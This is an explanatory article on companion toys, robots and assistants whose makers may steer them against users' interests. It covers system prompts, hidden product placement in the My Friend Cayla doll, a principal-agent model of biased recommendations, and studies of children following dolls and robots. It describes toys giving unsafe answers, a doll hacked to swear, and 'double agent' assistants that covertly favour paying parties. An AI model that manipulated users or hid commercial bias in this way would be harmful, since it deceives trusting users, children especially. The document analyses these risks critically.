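# Companion robots, toys and assistants that serve their controllers' goals over their users'

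## Who controls a companion device, and why its goals can differ from the user's

A companion device is a toy, robot, speaker or software assistant that people talk to often and treat as a friend, a pet or a helper. The idea predates current AI products. *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (Peltu and Wilks, 2008), a summary of an Oxford forum, described software agents and robots that stay with an owner for long periods, learn the owner's habits and wishes, and chat, advise and comfort without making technical demands. Its examples included the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet that "dies" if its owner neglects it, and Paro, a robot seal. Most of the researchers had kindly uses in mind, such as company for lonely old people or help with diet and exercise. The newest companion devices are AI toys, which are plush animals, dolls and small robots that connect to the internet and hold a conversation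 with a child. CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids* reported that companies were still marketing them to young children in November 2026.

The controller of a companion device is the party that decides what it says and does (a different sense from the "data controller" of privacy law). Several parties can influence those decisions. The user is the person who lives and talks with the device. The purchaser pays for it and is often someone else, such as a parent, a health insurer or a government agency. The controller's and user's goals diverge when the controller wants the device to achieve something other than what the user wants or would benefit from.

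| Party | What it can decide | What it may want |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Character, voice, memory, standing instructions, price | Sales, subscriptions, long hours of use |
| Supplier of the AI model | How the model tends to answer; which companies may use it | Fees, wide adoption, few scandals |
| Advertiser | Which products get a mention, if the maker sells mentions | Purchases |
| State | Which topics and viewpoints the law permits; which devices public money buys | Political loyalty, public order, cheaper care |
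| Purchaser | Whether the device enters the home, and some settings | A child who learns, a patient who takes the pills |
| User | What to talk about, and when to stop | Company, fun, help |

One company can occupy several rows at once.

### How an AI toy produces a sentence

*AI Teddy Bears*, a hands-on account of a $70 bear called Witpaw, describes a toy containing a small computer, a speaker and a battery. The bear has no chip that can run a language model, the AI system that produces its replies, so the model runs on someone else's machines.

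FoloToy's *Using Your Own API*, a technical guide from a company that makes talking bears, describes how the toy answers a child. The toy's microphone picks up the child's voice, and the toy streams the sound over the internet to a server, where software turns the speech into text. The server passes the text to a language model together with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the user normally does not see. The model composes a reply, a speech program turns it into sound in a chosen voice, and the toy plays it. Agora's *Architecture overview*, from a company that supplies parts and cloud services for such products, describes the same sequence.

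A controller can set what the toy says at almost every link in the supply chain. The supplier's training gives the model habits and opinions before the toymaker writes any instructions. The toymaker chooses the supplier and can switch later. FoloToy's *Getting Started*, for example, lists interchangeable American and Chinese services for the same toy. The toymaker can also set the toy's character. FoloToy's *Role Configuration* describes a settings file with seven roles, each with an opening line, a prompt and a limit on how many past exchanges the model sees. A sample prompt from FoloToy casts the toy as "fofu", a "kind and lively" companion who praises the child often, uses words a five-year-old understands and asks for her opinion to stimulate her curiosity. These instructions seem harmless, but an added sentence about a film, a breakfast cereal or a country would take effect in the same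 way, and the child would hear the result in the same voice.

The order of a device's instructions also matters. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes a research system in which children write the character of their own toy. The software puts an administrator's directive first, a safety directive second, and the child's profile after both. This order is sensible for safety, but it means that the child who designs the toy does not have final control over it. A sponsor's instruction placed first would take the same priority over the child's wishes.

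The maker can still control a toy after selling it. FoloToy's server can load changed roles without a restart, and its operator can write a separate role for a single toy, identified by its serial number. Two identical bears can therefore follow different instructions, and the bear a journalist tests may behave differently from the one a family talks to two months later. There is no sign that FoloToy has used the feature to mislead anyone. The guide is written for owners who want to run the server themselves, which makes them the controller, but few parents will do this. Witpaw's app had an easier option, a box where the owner could write a system prompt, but the bear ignored what the tester wrote there.

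A small company can do all of this. Tuya Smart, which supplies a platform for AI toys, advertises that its customers can design a toy's personality, memory and behaviour without training a model. According to *AI Teddy Bears*, FoloToy and the American toymaker Curio each have between two and ten staff. Model suppliers have great power over such toymakers but use it late. After the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, found that a FoloToy bear would explain how to light a fire and discuss sexual fetishes, OpenAI said it had blocked FoloToy's access to its models, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Yet when PIRG later tried the developer sign-up process at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, it found hardly any vetting.

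FoloToy had no plausible reason to want its bear to talk the way it did. Instructions strongly influence what a language model says but don't guarantee it, so an odd or alarming sentence from a toy may show that the controller failed to control it. Showing that the controller's goals differ from the user's takes more evidence, such as a contract, an instruction, or a pattern of behaviour that favours the controller.

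### Donath's argument

In *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, Donath (2018) used an investment company's advertisement to explain why control of this kind matters more in a companion than in a dishwasher. The advertisement showed a boy beside a lake with a metallic robot dog, and the company meant it to look hopeful. Donath asked who had programmed the dog and to whom it reported what the boy confided.

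Her reasoning begins with the wish to please. People rarely play fetch with one another because it is dull, but they play it with dogs because the dogs like it. Once people attribute a mind to a thing, they also assume it can form an opinion of them, and they adjust their behaviour to earn a good one. Donath cites a 1996 experiment in which people answered questions about themselves more honestly on a plain text screen than with a computer that had a human face and voice, where they presented themselves more favourably. Owners have always named their cars and talked to their dolls, but they had to imagine the mind themselves. Designers build social robots to seem to have one. Sony's engineers, for example, made their robot dog AIBO respond at once to a loud noise but hesitate before reacting to certain other things, as if it were thinking them over.

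People come to trust a companion through its outward signs. A calm face or a wagging tail is decent evidence about a living creature because its inner state helps produce the sign. In a robot, a designer adds the sign separately and can pair it with any program. People discuss private matters in front of a cat or a baby because neither can repeat them, but a robot kitten can transmit every word. Donath imagines two robots that may look the same and ask the same questions about your feelings. One runs a therapeutic program, while the other assesses your tastes and weak points for a marketing system or a government agency.

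Much of the research on persuasive robots has aimed to help people. Cynthia Breazeal, a leader of the field, wanted a mechanical Jiminy Cricket (the talking conscience in *Pinocchio*) that would nudge its owner toward smarter decisions. Jaap Ham and colleagues wrote about helping people walk better or take their pills. To do this, researchers have studied the pitch of a robot's voice, its gaze and its gestures. Donath objects that these techniques can also be used for other purposes, and a tone of voice that persuades someone to take a pill can also persuade them to buy a frying pan.

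Companion robots are expensive to make, which creates a motive to use them for advertising. The robot dog AIBO was priced well over $1,000, and in 1999 buyers in Japan bought a production run of 3,000 in 17 seconds. But the dogs cost so much to make that the line was still not profitable enough, and new management ended it in 2006. Donath compares this with the French newspaper *La Presse*, which in 1836 found that by running paid advertisements it could cut its price, gain readers and earn more. Magazines, buses and much of the web also came to use advertising to cover part of their costs. If people want robots but will not pay what they cost, she expects advertisers to make up the difference. Advertisers would gain a medium that can collect far more information about a household than a web page can, and that the household has come to like.

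Donath still calls AIBO "innocent." Its makers created an illusion of feeling, but they only wanted owners to like the dog and play with it, and they gave it no way to pry out secrets or sell anything. She contrasts it with Alexa, the voice assistant of the online retailer Amazon, and writes, "You are not, however, Alexa's owner: Alexa has customers." Buyers owned the whole AIBO, whereas Alexa runs on remote servers, where Amazon adds every request to a record of the user's earlier searches and purchases.

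Sony keeps some control over its newer AIBO robot dog after selling it. According to Literary Hub, the dog costs $2,899.99, relies on Sony's servers for part of its computing and memory, and needs a cloud subscription that is free for the first three years. Nobody suggests that it advertises anything, but an owner who has grown attached to it by then is in a poor position to bargain over the price of renewing the subscription.

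The point about outward signs is almost a matter of logic and hardly needs experimental evidence. The point about pleasing a machine needs plenty of it, because the 1996 study concerned how people describe themselves, and describing oneself kindly to a computer is very different from buying what it recommends. A physical body also doesn't reliably increase trust. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) reports some studies in which people trusted a physical robot no more than its on-screen version or a smart speaker, and healthcare studies in which people trusted a robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions.

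The advertising forecast has come true only in part, at least for toys. Six of the eight toys priced in *AI Teddy Bears* carry a monthly subscription of between $4.90 and $15, so the family is the visible source of income. A subscription also gives the maker an incentive to keep the child interested, because its income depends on it. The post values $60 a year, paid forever and discounted at 5 per cent, at $1,200 per toy. That figure is much too high because children outgrow bears, but even three years of payments are worth about $163 today, more than the $99 that several of these toys cost. Witpaw charges no subscription, although every conversation costs somebody money. The tester guessed, without evidence, that customers in China or buyers of the data might be paying.

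### One-sided bonds and double agents

In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, robotics researcher Scheutz (2011) traced the danger to one-sided attachment, in which a person grows fond of a robot that has no feelings to return. Between people, empathy and guilt usually restrain anyone who might exploit a friend's affection, but a robot has neither. Scheutz imagined a hacker who takes over a household robot and has it recommend products to an owner who trusts it. A manufacturer could do the same without breaking in, and its employees, though capable of guilt, never meet the owner.

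As a remedy, Scheutz suggested building robots with emotional processing of their own, as a basis for feelings about themselves and others. Even if this worked against hackers, it would be a weak safeguard against the company that controls the robot, because that company would have to build in the feelings meant to restrain it.

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that it is enough for users to know they are talking to a machine. People become attached to film characters they know are invented, and research has linked such one-sided relationships to impulse buying. Shoppers also expect a salesperson to size up their clothes and manner, but a sales robot could track tiny movements of their faces with high-speed cameras while searching their public social-media records, and show no outward sign of doing either. Berzuk and colleagues do not report a shop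 where a robot does this.

In *AI and Trust* (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that people mistake services for friends because the word "trust" has two meanings. Interpersonal trust rests on a person's morals and reputation, while social trust rests on laws and security technology and lets strangers deal with one another. A friend and the post office will both probably deliver your package across town, but only your confidence in the friend depends on character. Companies profit from this confusion, and Schneier expects AI to make it worse because it talks, because people will often have no alternative to it, and because an assistant must know you intimately to act for you.

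Schneier calls such services "double agents" because they work for the user and secretly for their owners. In a talk, he asks whether a chatbot suggested a hotel because it was the best deal or because the hotel paid, and whether a political party's money influenced the chatbot's account of a political question. Neither question is based on a documented kickback. Schneier also holds that corporations are as immoral as they can get away with, which is a stronger claim than is needed to explain the effect. Simple arithmetic shows that a fairly decent company giving its own income a modest weight is enough to produce it.

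### The principal-agent problem, with numbers

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone who acts for you has their own interests and you cannot fully check their work, as with a financial adviser who earns commission. With a companion device, the agent is the controller, because the device itself has no stake in the outcome. Schneier likewise insists that responsibility lies with the people and companies that build, train and direct AI systems. A toy commonly has two principals, the parent who pays for it and the child who talks to it, and they may want different things.

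A controller can use a device to persuade or manipulate its user. A smart speaker persuades when it gives reasons the person can weigh, such as that the cheaper kettle has a shorter guarantee. A toy bear that sounds hurt when a child turns down a certain cereal is manipulative, because it bypasses the child's judgement. (Donath uses "persuasion" for both.) A recommendation that someone has secretly paid for is hard to classify as either, because the device's reasons may all be true, but the listener doesn't know about the payment, which would lead her to discount them.

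The following numbers are illustrative and measure nothing real. Suppose a device gives every option a score of

u + λr

and recommends the option with the highest score. Here u is the value to the user, r is the payment to the controller, and λ (lambda) is the weight that the controller gives to payment. With λ at zero the device is perfectly loyal. Option A has u = 10 and r = 0. Option B has u = 9 and r = 3. A scores 10 whatever λ may be, and B scores 9 + 3λ, so B wins once 3λ exceeds 1, that is, once λ exceeds 1/3. The controller need not be greedy. It can care about the user's benefit more than twice as much as about its own income, unit for unit, and still recommend B. And r does not have to be money; it could stand for extra minutes of use, or for one more hearing of a favoured opinion.

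The user gets 9 where she could have had 10, and she would hardly notice, because the device recommends only B, which is a good product, and she never sees A. Her loss is also limited, because the device prefers the option that pays more only when her loss is smaller than λ times the extra payment. If λ is 1/2, for example, an extra payment of 3 can only lead to a loss of less than 1.5. A low λ therefore produces many small losses, none large enough to cause a scandal.

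Repeated comparison can reveal the bias. Suppose a tester asks a device ten questions, each with two options that are equally good for the user, only one of which pays the controller. A loyal device that breaks ties at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of naming the paying option all ten times, while a device with any positive λ would always do so. A tester who knows which options pay the controller could therefore expose the bias in an afternoon. This is harder for a user who knows nothing about the payments. Suppose she rates each recommendation afterwards, and her ratings typically vary by about two points either way because of mood and luck. To tell an average of 9 from an average of 10 with reasonable confidence, she would need to rate around thirty choices from the device and thirty from a neutral source.

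Children do test their toys, but not for whose goals they serve. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) describes sessions in which children gave AI toys multiplication and long division problems, teased and insulted them, and questioned whether they were real. Two boys tried to override a toy but ended up accommodating its limits. This kind of quizzing can reveal that a toy cannot divide, but it would not reveal that a toy that divides correctly also favors one brand.

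### When interests coincide, and when the market corrects a divergence

There is a good case that these concerns exaggerate a rare problem. A maker needs satisfied customers. Families stop paying for a bear that bores the child, and people stop asking an assistant that recommends bad hotels. A product whose seller pays for a mention may also be the best one, in which case the user loses nothing. Advertising can also lower prices for users. It made *La Presse* cheaper for its readers, and a sponsor could make a useful robot affordable for a household that could never afford an AIBO.

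Users may also want a device to influence them. Donath expects some owners to ask their robots to encourage them through diets and exercise, and welcomes this. The National (2025) reported that PIRG, despite its criticism, told parents that chatbots could give children personal support in learning, and pointed to research in which chatbots improved language and literacy skills. Andriella and colleagues cite a study in which an adaptive robot tutor in the same room as the learner produced larger gains than a voice or screen that adapted in the same way. They also distinguish changes to a robot's behaviour that the user specifies from changes that the robot's own programming initiates, which helps in judging such cases. The changes users specify are easier to see but require more effort from them. A user's request also covers only the influence they asked for, so someone who asks a speaker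 to keep pushing them to run has not agreed to let it choose their running shoes.

What a child wants can also differ from what is good for her. A toy that refuses to chat at midnight frustrates her but serves her interests, as does a safety directive that overrides her own settings. Overruling a user is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a device's goals diverge from the user's interests.

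Competition and reputation work well when people can see a fault, know whom to blame, and can leave. FoloToy's bear was such a case. PIRG published what the bear had said, anyone could understand the problem, parents had other toys to choose from, and the company changed the product. A bias of the u + λr kind is much harder to correct this way. Competition still limits λ, because users eventually notice the loss and leave, but the harder the loss is to detect, the higher λ can go. An honest rival with λ at zero gains little if it cannot prove the difference, because a dishonest company can make the same promise.

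People also find it harder to give up a product they regard as a friend. A parent who cancels a subscription may have to explain to a four-year-old why the toy bear has stopped talking. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews products for families, found in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) that all three toys it tested had features that encourage attachment, such as remembering past conversations and using the child's name. In its national poll, only 22 per cent of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion, and 56 per cent expressly did not. Companies may be ignoring what parents want, or they may equally be serving the 22 per cent, since the poll asked parents in general and not only those who had bought an AI toy.

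When buyers are not in the room, they learn little about how a toy behaves, so its reputation reflects little of that behaviour. Some makers offer a partial remedy. Curio told NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that it encourages parents to monitor conversations through its app, and two of the three toys that Common Sense Media tested supply written transcripts. Yet of the parents in the poll whose children used AI toys, 4 per cent said that the toy had said something inappropriate and 33 per cent did not know. Common Sense Media's testers judged 27 per cent of the outputs unsuitable, but they were looking for problems, so their figure does not describe ordinary play. The 33 per cent matters more for whether the market can correct faults, because those parents did not know whether the toy had said things that they would have recognised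 as inappropriate at once on hearing them. A slight preference for one film or brand would be harder to recognise.

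## My Friend Cayla, the doll that praised Disney films

My Friend Cayla was an 18-inch talking doll for children aged four and up. It went on sale in 2014 for about $70. By late 2016, the Norwegian version of its app had at least 10,000 downloads in Google's store alone. The company marketed Cayla as "not just a doll" but "a real friend", as Roberts (2016) reported in *Privacy Groups Claim These Popular Dolls Spy on Kids*. It also sold i-Que, a talking robot for boys that worked in nearly the same way, for about $120.

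Both toys came out years before toymakers began using language models. The toys recited opinions that somebody had written in advance, and outsiders extracted and read the text.

### How the doll produced an answer

Cayla contained a microphone, a speaker and a Bluetooth radio, but did not process conversations itself. The Scandinavian consultancy Bouvet, in *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016), described the doll as in effect a hands-free headset for a phone or tablet. The child's voice travelled over Bluetooth to an app on the parent's phone, and software from Nuance Communications, an American speech-recognition company, turned it into text.

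The app then looked for an answer either online or in a list of ready-made replies. If the child asked a factual question, such as who Barack Obama was, the app sent a keyword to Wikipedia and the doll recited a passage from the article word for word. Questions about the weather went to a weather website. For personal questions, such as the doll's favourite colour, the app chose a reply from the list. A company had written these replies, which made Cayla seem like a person, but a parent who tested the doll by asking about capital cities would mostly have heard Wikipedia.

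Unlike a toy that runs on a language model, Cayla could express only the opinions on its list, so none of them was an accident. In January 2015, Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, altered the phrases on the list and made Cayla swear. "She would say anything we wanted," the firm's founder, Ken Munro, told *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. Genesis Toys, the doll's maker, then encrypted the list, but Pen Test Partners had made Cayla swear again by November.

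It is harder to say which company was the controller. Genesis made the toys and a company called ToyQuest made the apps, but nobody has established which of them wrote the doll's lines. The paperwork also didn't clearly separate the two companies. In its *Complaint regarding user agreements and privacy policies for internet-connected toys* (2016), the Norwegian Consumer Council noted that Cayla's terms of use named ToyQuest as the contracting party, while Google's store listed a Genesis company as the app's supplier. Both gave the same address in a Hong Kong industrial building.

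### What the Norwegian investigators found

The Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016) compared Cayla, i-Que and Hello Barbie, a talking doll from the American toymaker Mattel. The Council's staff assessed the toys' terms of use and privacy policies against consumer-protection criteria. They also hired Bouvet to monitor what the toys sent over the internet and test how easily a stranger could connect to them. Bouvet extracted the ready-made replies from the Cayla and i-Que apps, and the Council attached them to its complaint, with one appendix entitled "Advertising in the toys".

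Cayla's replies included many references to Disney films and to cartoons from the children's channel Nickelodeon. Its favourite film was Disney's *The Little Mermaid*, and its favourite song was "Let It Go" from Disney's *Frozen*. The doll told children it loved going to Disneyland and wanted to visit Epcot, a park at Disney World in Florida. American campaigners who used the Norwegian research counted dozens of such phrases.

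The evidence of a commercial tie came from ToyQuest's website, which listed licensing agreements with several large children's brands, including Disney and Nickelodeon. In the body of *#Toyfail*, the Council wrote that the line about *The Little Mermaid* "can be a case of marketing", but it stated more firmly in its press release, *Connected toys violate European consumer law* (2016), that "kids are subject to hidden marketing".

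The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because product placement means a paid or arranged mention, and investigators documented Cayla's mentions of Disney but no arrangement behind them. A licence normally lets a toy company use a brand's characters for a fee, so money would usually flow from ToyQuest to Disney. ToyQuest might still have gained from the phrases, by pleasing an important partner or by helping to sell any Disney toys it made. But the writers may also have had no commercial purpose. *Frozen* had come out shortly before the doll did, and "Let It Go" would have been an obvious choice in 2014 for the favourite song of a little girl's friend.

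Mattel's Hello Barbie talked happily about its friends and pets, which Mattel sold separately. Because Mattel both controlled the conversation and sold the products mentioned in it, we can see that its goals differed from the child's without having to find a contract. Mattel's partner ToyTalk, which ran the doll's speech system, promised not to use children's data to advertise to them, but Barbie could mention a pet that was for sale without breaking that promise.

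The investigators also found that Cayla and i-Que would not discuss certain subjects. The Norwegian apps blocked the words for "homosexual", "bisexual", "lesbian" and "atheism", but not those for "heterosexual" or "Christianity". The British version apparently blocked "gay marriage". The filter also covered violence, incest and religion in general, so it looks more like a company trying to avoid trouble than one promoting a point of view. It still gave children a lopsided picture, which was harder to notice than the Disney lines because a child might repeat a doll's remark about a film but will rarely mention a subject that never came up.

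### What the complaints alleged and how the companies replied

On 6 December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council complained to Norway's data protection authority and its consumer ombudsman. It asked whether the scripted answers broke the rules on marketing to children, and whether the terms of use broke privacy law. On the same day four American groups, led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

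Most of the American complaint concerned privacy. The groups alleged that Genesis and Nuance recorded young children without proper parental consent, in breach of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Davis (2016), in *FTC Complaint Focuses on Data Privacy of Internet-Connected Toys*, reported that the app checked that an adult was agreeing to the terms by asking the user to add 11 and 16. The terms were more than 3,800 words long and appeared in a small pop-up window.

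A shorter part of the complaint accused Genesis of a "deceptive failure" to disclose product placement. The groups argued that the company had programmed both toys to praise Disney products without telling anyone this was advertising, and that young children could not recognise that it was. They were less sure whether Genesis and Disney had an agreement, and asked the FTC to investigate. In WISH-TV's *Is your child's toy spying on you?*, Josh Golin of the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, one of the complainants, spoke only of a "real possibility" of product placement.

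Disney told ABC News, which it owns, that it had no agreement with Genesis and had not known that its parks and films were in the doll's script, according to WEIS Radio's *Consumer Advocacy Groups Say Interactive Toys 'Cayla' and 'i-Que' Lack Protections*. The denial of an agreement does not cover ToyQuest, the company that advertised a Disney licence. Disney's statement that it did not know about the script would also rule out having arranged the praise with ToyQuest, and no one has produced evidence against it. If it is true, the doll praised Disney in thousands of homes without Disney having requested or paid for it.

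Genesis did not answer ABC News or Roberts. *Communications of the ACM* asked Genesis, ToyQuest, Nuance and the British distributor, Vivid, for comment, and none responded. Nuance did post a reply on its website, saying that it did not use or sell voice data for marketing or advertising, but its privacy policy reserved the right to use the information it collected for both.

The toys' privacy policy also allowed Genesis to show targeted advertisements based on personal information, but Bouvet saw no sign that it did. The app sent what appeared to be sound files to an internet address in Burlington, Massachusetts, Nuance's home city, but the testers observed no user data going to Genesis. They tested each app for a limited time and could have missed something. Still, the available evidence suggests that Cayla told every child the same things about Disney.

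### Why a doll's favourite film differs from a television advertisement

A television advertisement interrupts the programme with different music and an unfamiliar voice naming a product. A small child may not understand its purpose, but a parent in the room can say "that's an advert", and the child can gradually learn to recognise others.

Nothing in Cayla's remark about *The Little Mermaid* would show a child that it was advertising. It could come in answer to her own question, in the voice that had just read her a story, and it did not ask her to buy anything. It was also a statement of taste, which she could not disprove the way she could an advertisement's suggestion that a toy flies. The remark gave her something in common with the doll if she already loved the film, or a reason to want to see it if she had not. Donath's point that people adjust their behaviour to please a companion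 would apply here if the child believes the doll has opinions. Experiments on whether children follow a talking doll or robot test how strong this effect is.

Toys have promoted films for decades. A doll of the heroine of *Frozen* advertises the film, but its box shows the film's name, so the parent who buys it knows what it is promoting and may well be buying it for that reason. Genesis sold Cayla as a friend, and a buyer would have had no reason to expect the doll to give opinions about theme parks.

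Parents were also unlikely to hear much of the script, because the phrases came up only when a conversation turned to the right subject, often in a child's bedroom. Parents could play back Hello Barbie's recordings through an online account, but Cayla and i-Que had no accounts, so a parent who was not in the room had no record of the conversation. A consultancy had to extract the full list of phrases from the app.

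Even parents who heard one of the phrases might not have recognized it as promotion. Jennifer Babich, a mother in New Jersey whose four-year-old had the doll, told Davis that her family had just come back from a Disney park when her daughter asked Cayla about it. "It didn't feel like it was product placement," she said. She may have been right, since her daughter raised the subject and would have been disappointed if the doll had nothing to say about Disney. But a parent who hears one friendly answer cannot tell whether it is part of a pattern, and a skilfully written promotion would have felt the same. Babich was much more troubled to learn that the doll sent audio files to another company.

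### Withdrawals, a German ban and the FTC

Shops reacted faster than regulators. EPIC (2017) reported that by January 2017 Walmart, Toys "R" Us and stores across Europe had stopped selling the toys, and that Senator Edward Markey had begun an inquiry into the data practices of Genesis and Nuance. But in *German doll ban illustrates flaws in product safety regulation* (2017), the Norwegian Consumer Council complained that shops in Britain and Norway were still selling Cayla that February. At the end of the year, the Consumer Federation of America (2017) named Amazon as the one major retailer still selling the toys.

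Germany took the most drastic step by banning the doll. On 17 February 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), the federal agency that regulates telecommunications, announced the ban and told parents to destroy any Cayla dolls they had. The law firm CMS explains in *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?* that the agency relied on section 90 of the Telecommunications Act, which forbids people to make, import, sell or own certain concealed transmitters. The section applied to Cayla because it looked like a doll and contained a hidden microphone that a stranger could use. Bouvet had found that any phone could connect to the doll from up to 13 metres away in the open, without a code or a button press.

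The German agency banned Cayla under Section 90, a rule about spying equipment, so it did not need to consider what the doll told children. The Norwegian Consumer Council welcomed the ban but regretted that Germany had to use such a law because European product-safety rules did not cover digital risks. The council warned that unwitting owners could face fines of up to €25,000.

In late 2017, France's data protection authority gave Genesis formal notice to fix its privacy and security faults within two months. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the authority later closed the case, after Genesis had dealt with several of the problems and the authority had checked the company's claims. That case did not concern the toys' remarks about Disney either.

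The Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), the part of the American advertising industry's self-regulation system that deals with children, examined a later version of the doll, My Friend Cayla Party Time. It sent Genesis ten questions about data collection, the privacy policy, security and the claim on the packaging that the doll had "Kid Safe Internet". None of them concerned the doll's praise for films or theme parks. Genesis gave no substantive answer to two letters, so on 12 July 2017 CARU (2017) referred the company to the FTC. CARU had opened a privacy review, which explains the choice of questions, but it might have been expected to ask about the praise as well, because it also enforces the industry's guidelines on advertising to children and the phrases had been in the news for seven months.

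The FTC had promised to "carefully review" the original complaint, and on 10 January 2017 it confirmed that a review was under way, according to the law firm King & Spalding. In February, EPIC protested in *German Agency Tells Parents to Destroy "My Friend Cayla" Dolls* (2017) that the FTC had failed to act. In December, a year after filing the complaint, the campaigners were still calling for action. There is no known FTC case against Genesis over the recordings or the Disney phrases, and no known decision by the Norwegian ombudsman on whether the phrases were unlawful marketing.

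### Why the rules caught the microphone and missed the promotion

Laws against hidden marketing existed, but violations were hard to prove. The Norwegian Consumer Council cited a European directive on unfair commercial practices and the chapter of Norway's marketing law that protects children, and the FTC could act against deceptive advertising. Anyone with a phone could show that Cayla accepted connections from strangers, and under German law it made no difference whether Genesis had intended this. To show hidden advertising, however, a regulator would probably have had to find out why someone wrote Cayla's lines about Disney films. Any surviving evidence was in contracts and emails that consumer groups had no power to demand. The FTC could have demanded them, so the groups asked it to look into the relationship between Genesis and Disney.

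Regulators also had a decent reason to deal with the microphone first. A stranger who can talk to a child in her bedroom is a more urgent problem than a doll that praises Disney films. When shops withdrew Cayla, they withdrew its script too, so the privacy rules indirectly protected children from whatever promotion it contained.

This protection depends on the toy having both faults. Mattel's Hello Barbie was more secure than Cayla. It encrypted its internet connection, recorded only while someone held down a button, and required parents to consent by email before their children could use it. The Norwegian Consumer Council criticised its terms at length but filed no complaint about it, no doubt partly because Mattel did not sell it in Europe. None of these safeguards affected Barbie's remarks about other Mattel products. Genesis could likewise have added a pairing button and a clear privacy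 notice to Cayla and kept every Disney line.

A duty to disclose would have addressed the problem more directly. If companies had been required to publish the brand names in a toy's script and any commercial ties to those brands, parents could have judged Cayla's lines without anyone having to prove a motive. This would have been easy for a doll with a fixed list of phrases. It is much harder for a toy that runs on a language model, because it has no complete list of phrases to publish, but its maker could still disclose the toy's system prompt and sponsors.

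Nobody appears to have measured whether Cayla's phrases changed what children asked for. The Norwegian investigators examined contracts, apps and radio signals, not children, and the American complaint relied on their research. Sales figures would not settle the question, because millions of girls who had never played with a talking doll also wanted *Frozen* toys in those years. An experiment would have been fairly easy, since Pen Test Partners had already shown how to rewrite the doll's list of phrases. Researchers could have given some children the original Cayla and others a copy programmed to name an obscure film as its favourite, then later offered both groups a choice of films. An obscure film would have been a better test than a Disney one, because hardly any child would have asked for it without the doll.

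## Experiments on whether people follow a talking doll or robot

Williams, Breazeal and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used Cayla to test whether a talking doll could change children's judgements (*My Doll Says It's OK*, 2018). They recruited 40 children aged four to ten. The researchers chose the doll's answers and sent the sound to its speaker from a phone, so they were its controllers during each session.

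Each child first sat alone with a tablet and answered five questions about whether something was "OK or not OK". Two questions were about moral rules (teasing and hitting another child) and three were about conventions (taking out a toy during snack time, standing during story time and wearing a costume to daycare). Twelve children then played noughts and crosses with Cayla, 14 played with an adult who had instructions to be silly and lose at least half the games, and 14 had no partner. All the children then answered the five questions again. The doll or the adult answered first and always said "OK", but did not argue if the child disagreed.

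Williams and colleagues counted how often a child switched from "not OK" to "OK". Children with the doll switched more often than children with no partner. The median child switched one answer in five with the doll and two in five with the adult. The adult changed answers about conventions but had no statistically significant effect on moral answers. The doll had the opposite pattern of effects, which surprised the researchers because children usually give way more easily on conventions.

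That reversal may be a product of small numbers. The median child with the doll switched a third of the answers about conventions and none of the moral ones, and the moral effect appeared only in comparison with the control group. The researchers made six such comparisons. A strict correction for that many would require a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the partner had no effect) below about 0.008. The adult's overall effect meets that threshold (0.004), but the doll's overall effect (0.048) and its effect on moral answers (0.033) do not.

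Children may also change their answers without changing their beliefs. When Cayla said teasing was OK, one child, whom the researchers call Jamie, stared at the doll and chose "not OK". When the doll approved of the next thing too, Jamie looked at it again and chose "OK" for that question and the two after it. Williams and colleagues suggest that some children were just testing what the doll would do.

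### Why the doll could not get the box open

Thirty-one of the children went on to a harder test. A researcher gave each child a box containing a treat, asked the child not to look inside, and left the room for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to open the box, starting with a remark about the surprise inside and ending with a direct suggestion to look.

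Eight children opened the box early, and six of them were with the adult. Children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, slightly longer than children with no partner. Many scolded it. One boy told Cayla it was being "very naughty" and moved the box out of its reach. The children plainly did not treat the doll as an authority, and some seemed to see it as a younger child who had not learned the rules. Only eight children took this test with the doll, too few to rule out a modest influence.

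The doll failed to sway children when it contradicted an adult who had just given an instruction. A doll that calls *The Little Mermaid* a wonderful film contradicts nobody, and children have no rule about films to defend. They might therefore follow a doll's tastes more readily than its views on hitting, but the experiment did not test this.

The children's opinions of the doll did not predict whether they followed it. One boy never followed Cayla's answers and often told the doll it was wrong, but said in the questionnaire that it always told the truth because "she is a very nice doll". Parents may therefore learn little about whether a child follows a toy by asking whether she believes it.

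### Three robots and a line

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. When they did, the students gave it too about a third of the time. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with three Nao robots, which are humanoids 58 centimetres tall. The robots answered before the participant, and all three were wrong in 12 of the 18 rounds. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half.

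Sixty adults took part, 20 alone, 20 with three people and 20 with the robots. Adults who sat with other people were significantly less accurate than those who worked alone, but adults who sat with the robots were not. The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school near Plymouth, England. The 22 who sat with the robots did significantly worse than the 21 who worked alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong. Novelty or nerves would not explain this, because they would have hurt the children's answers in the other rounds too.

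Vollmer and colleagues report that 74 per cent of the children's wrong answers in those rounds matched the robots'. That figure covers only the wrong answers. The published statistics imply that 65 of the 264 answers were wrong, and that 48 of those matched. Each round had two wrong lines to choose from, so if ordinary mistakes split evenly between them, about 17 of the 48 matches would have happened anyway. That leaves about 31, or between one and two per child in twelve attempts. This is still a real effect, since the children could see the right answer on the screen.

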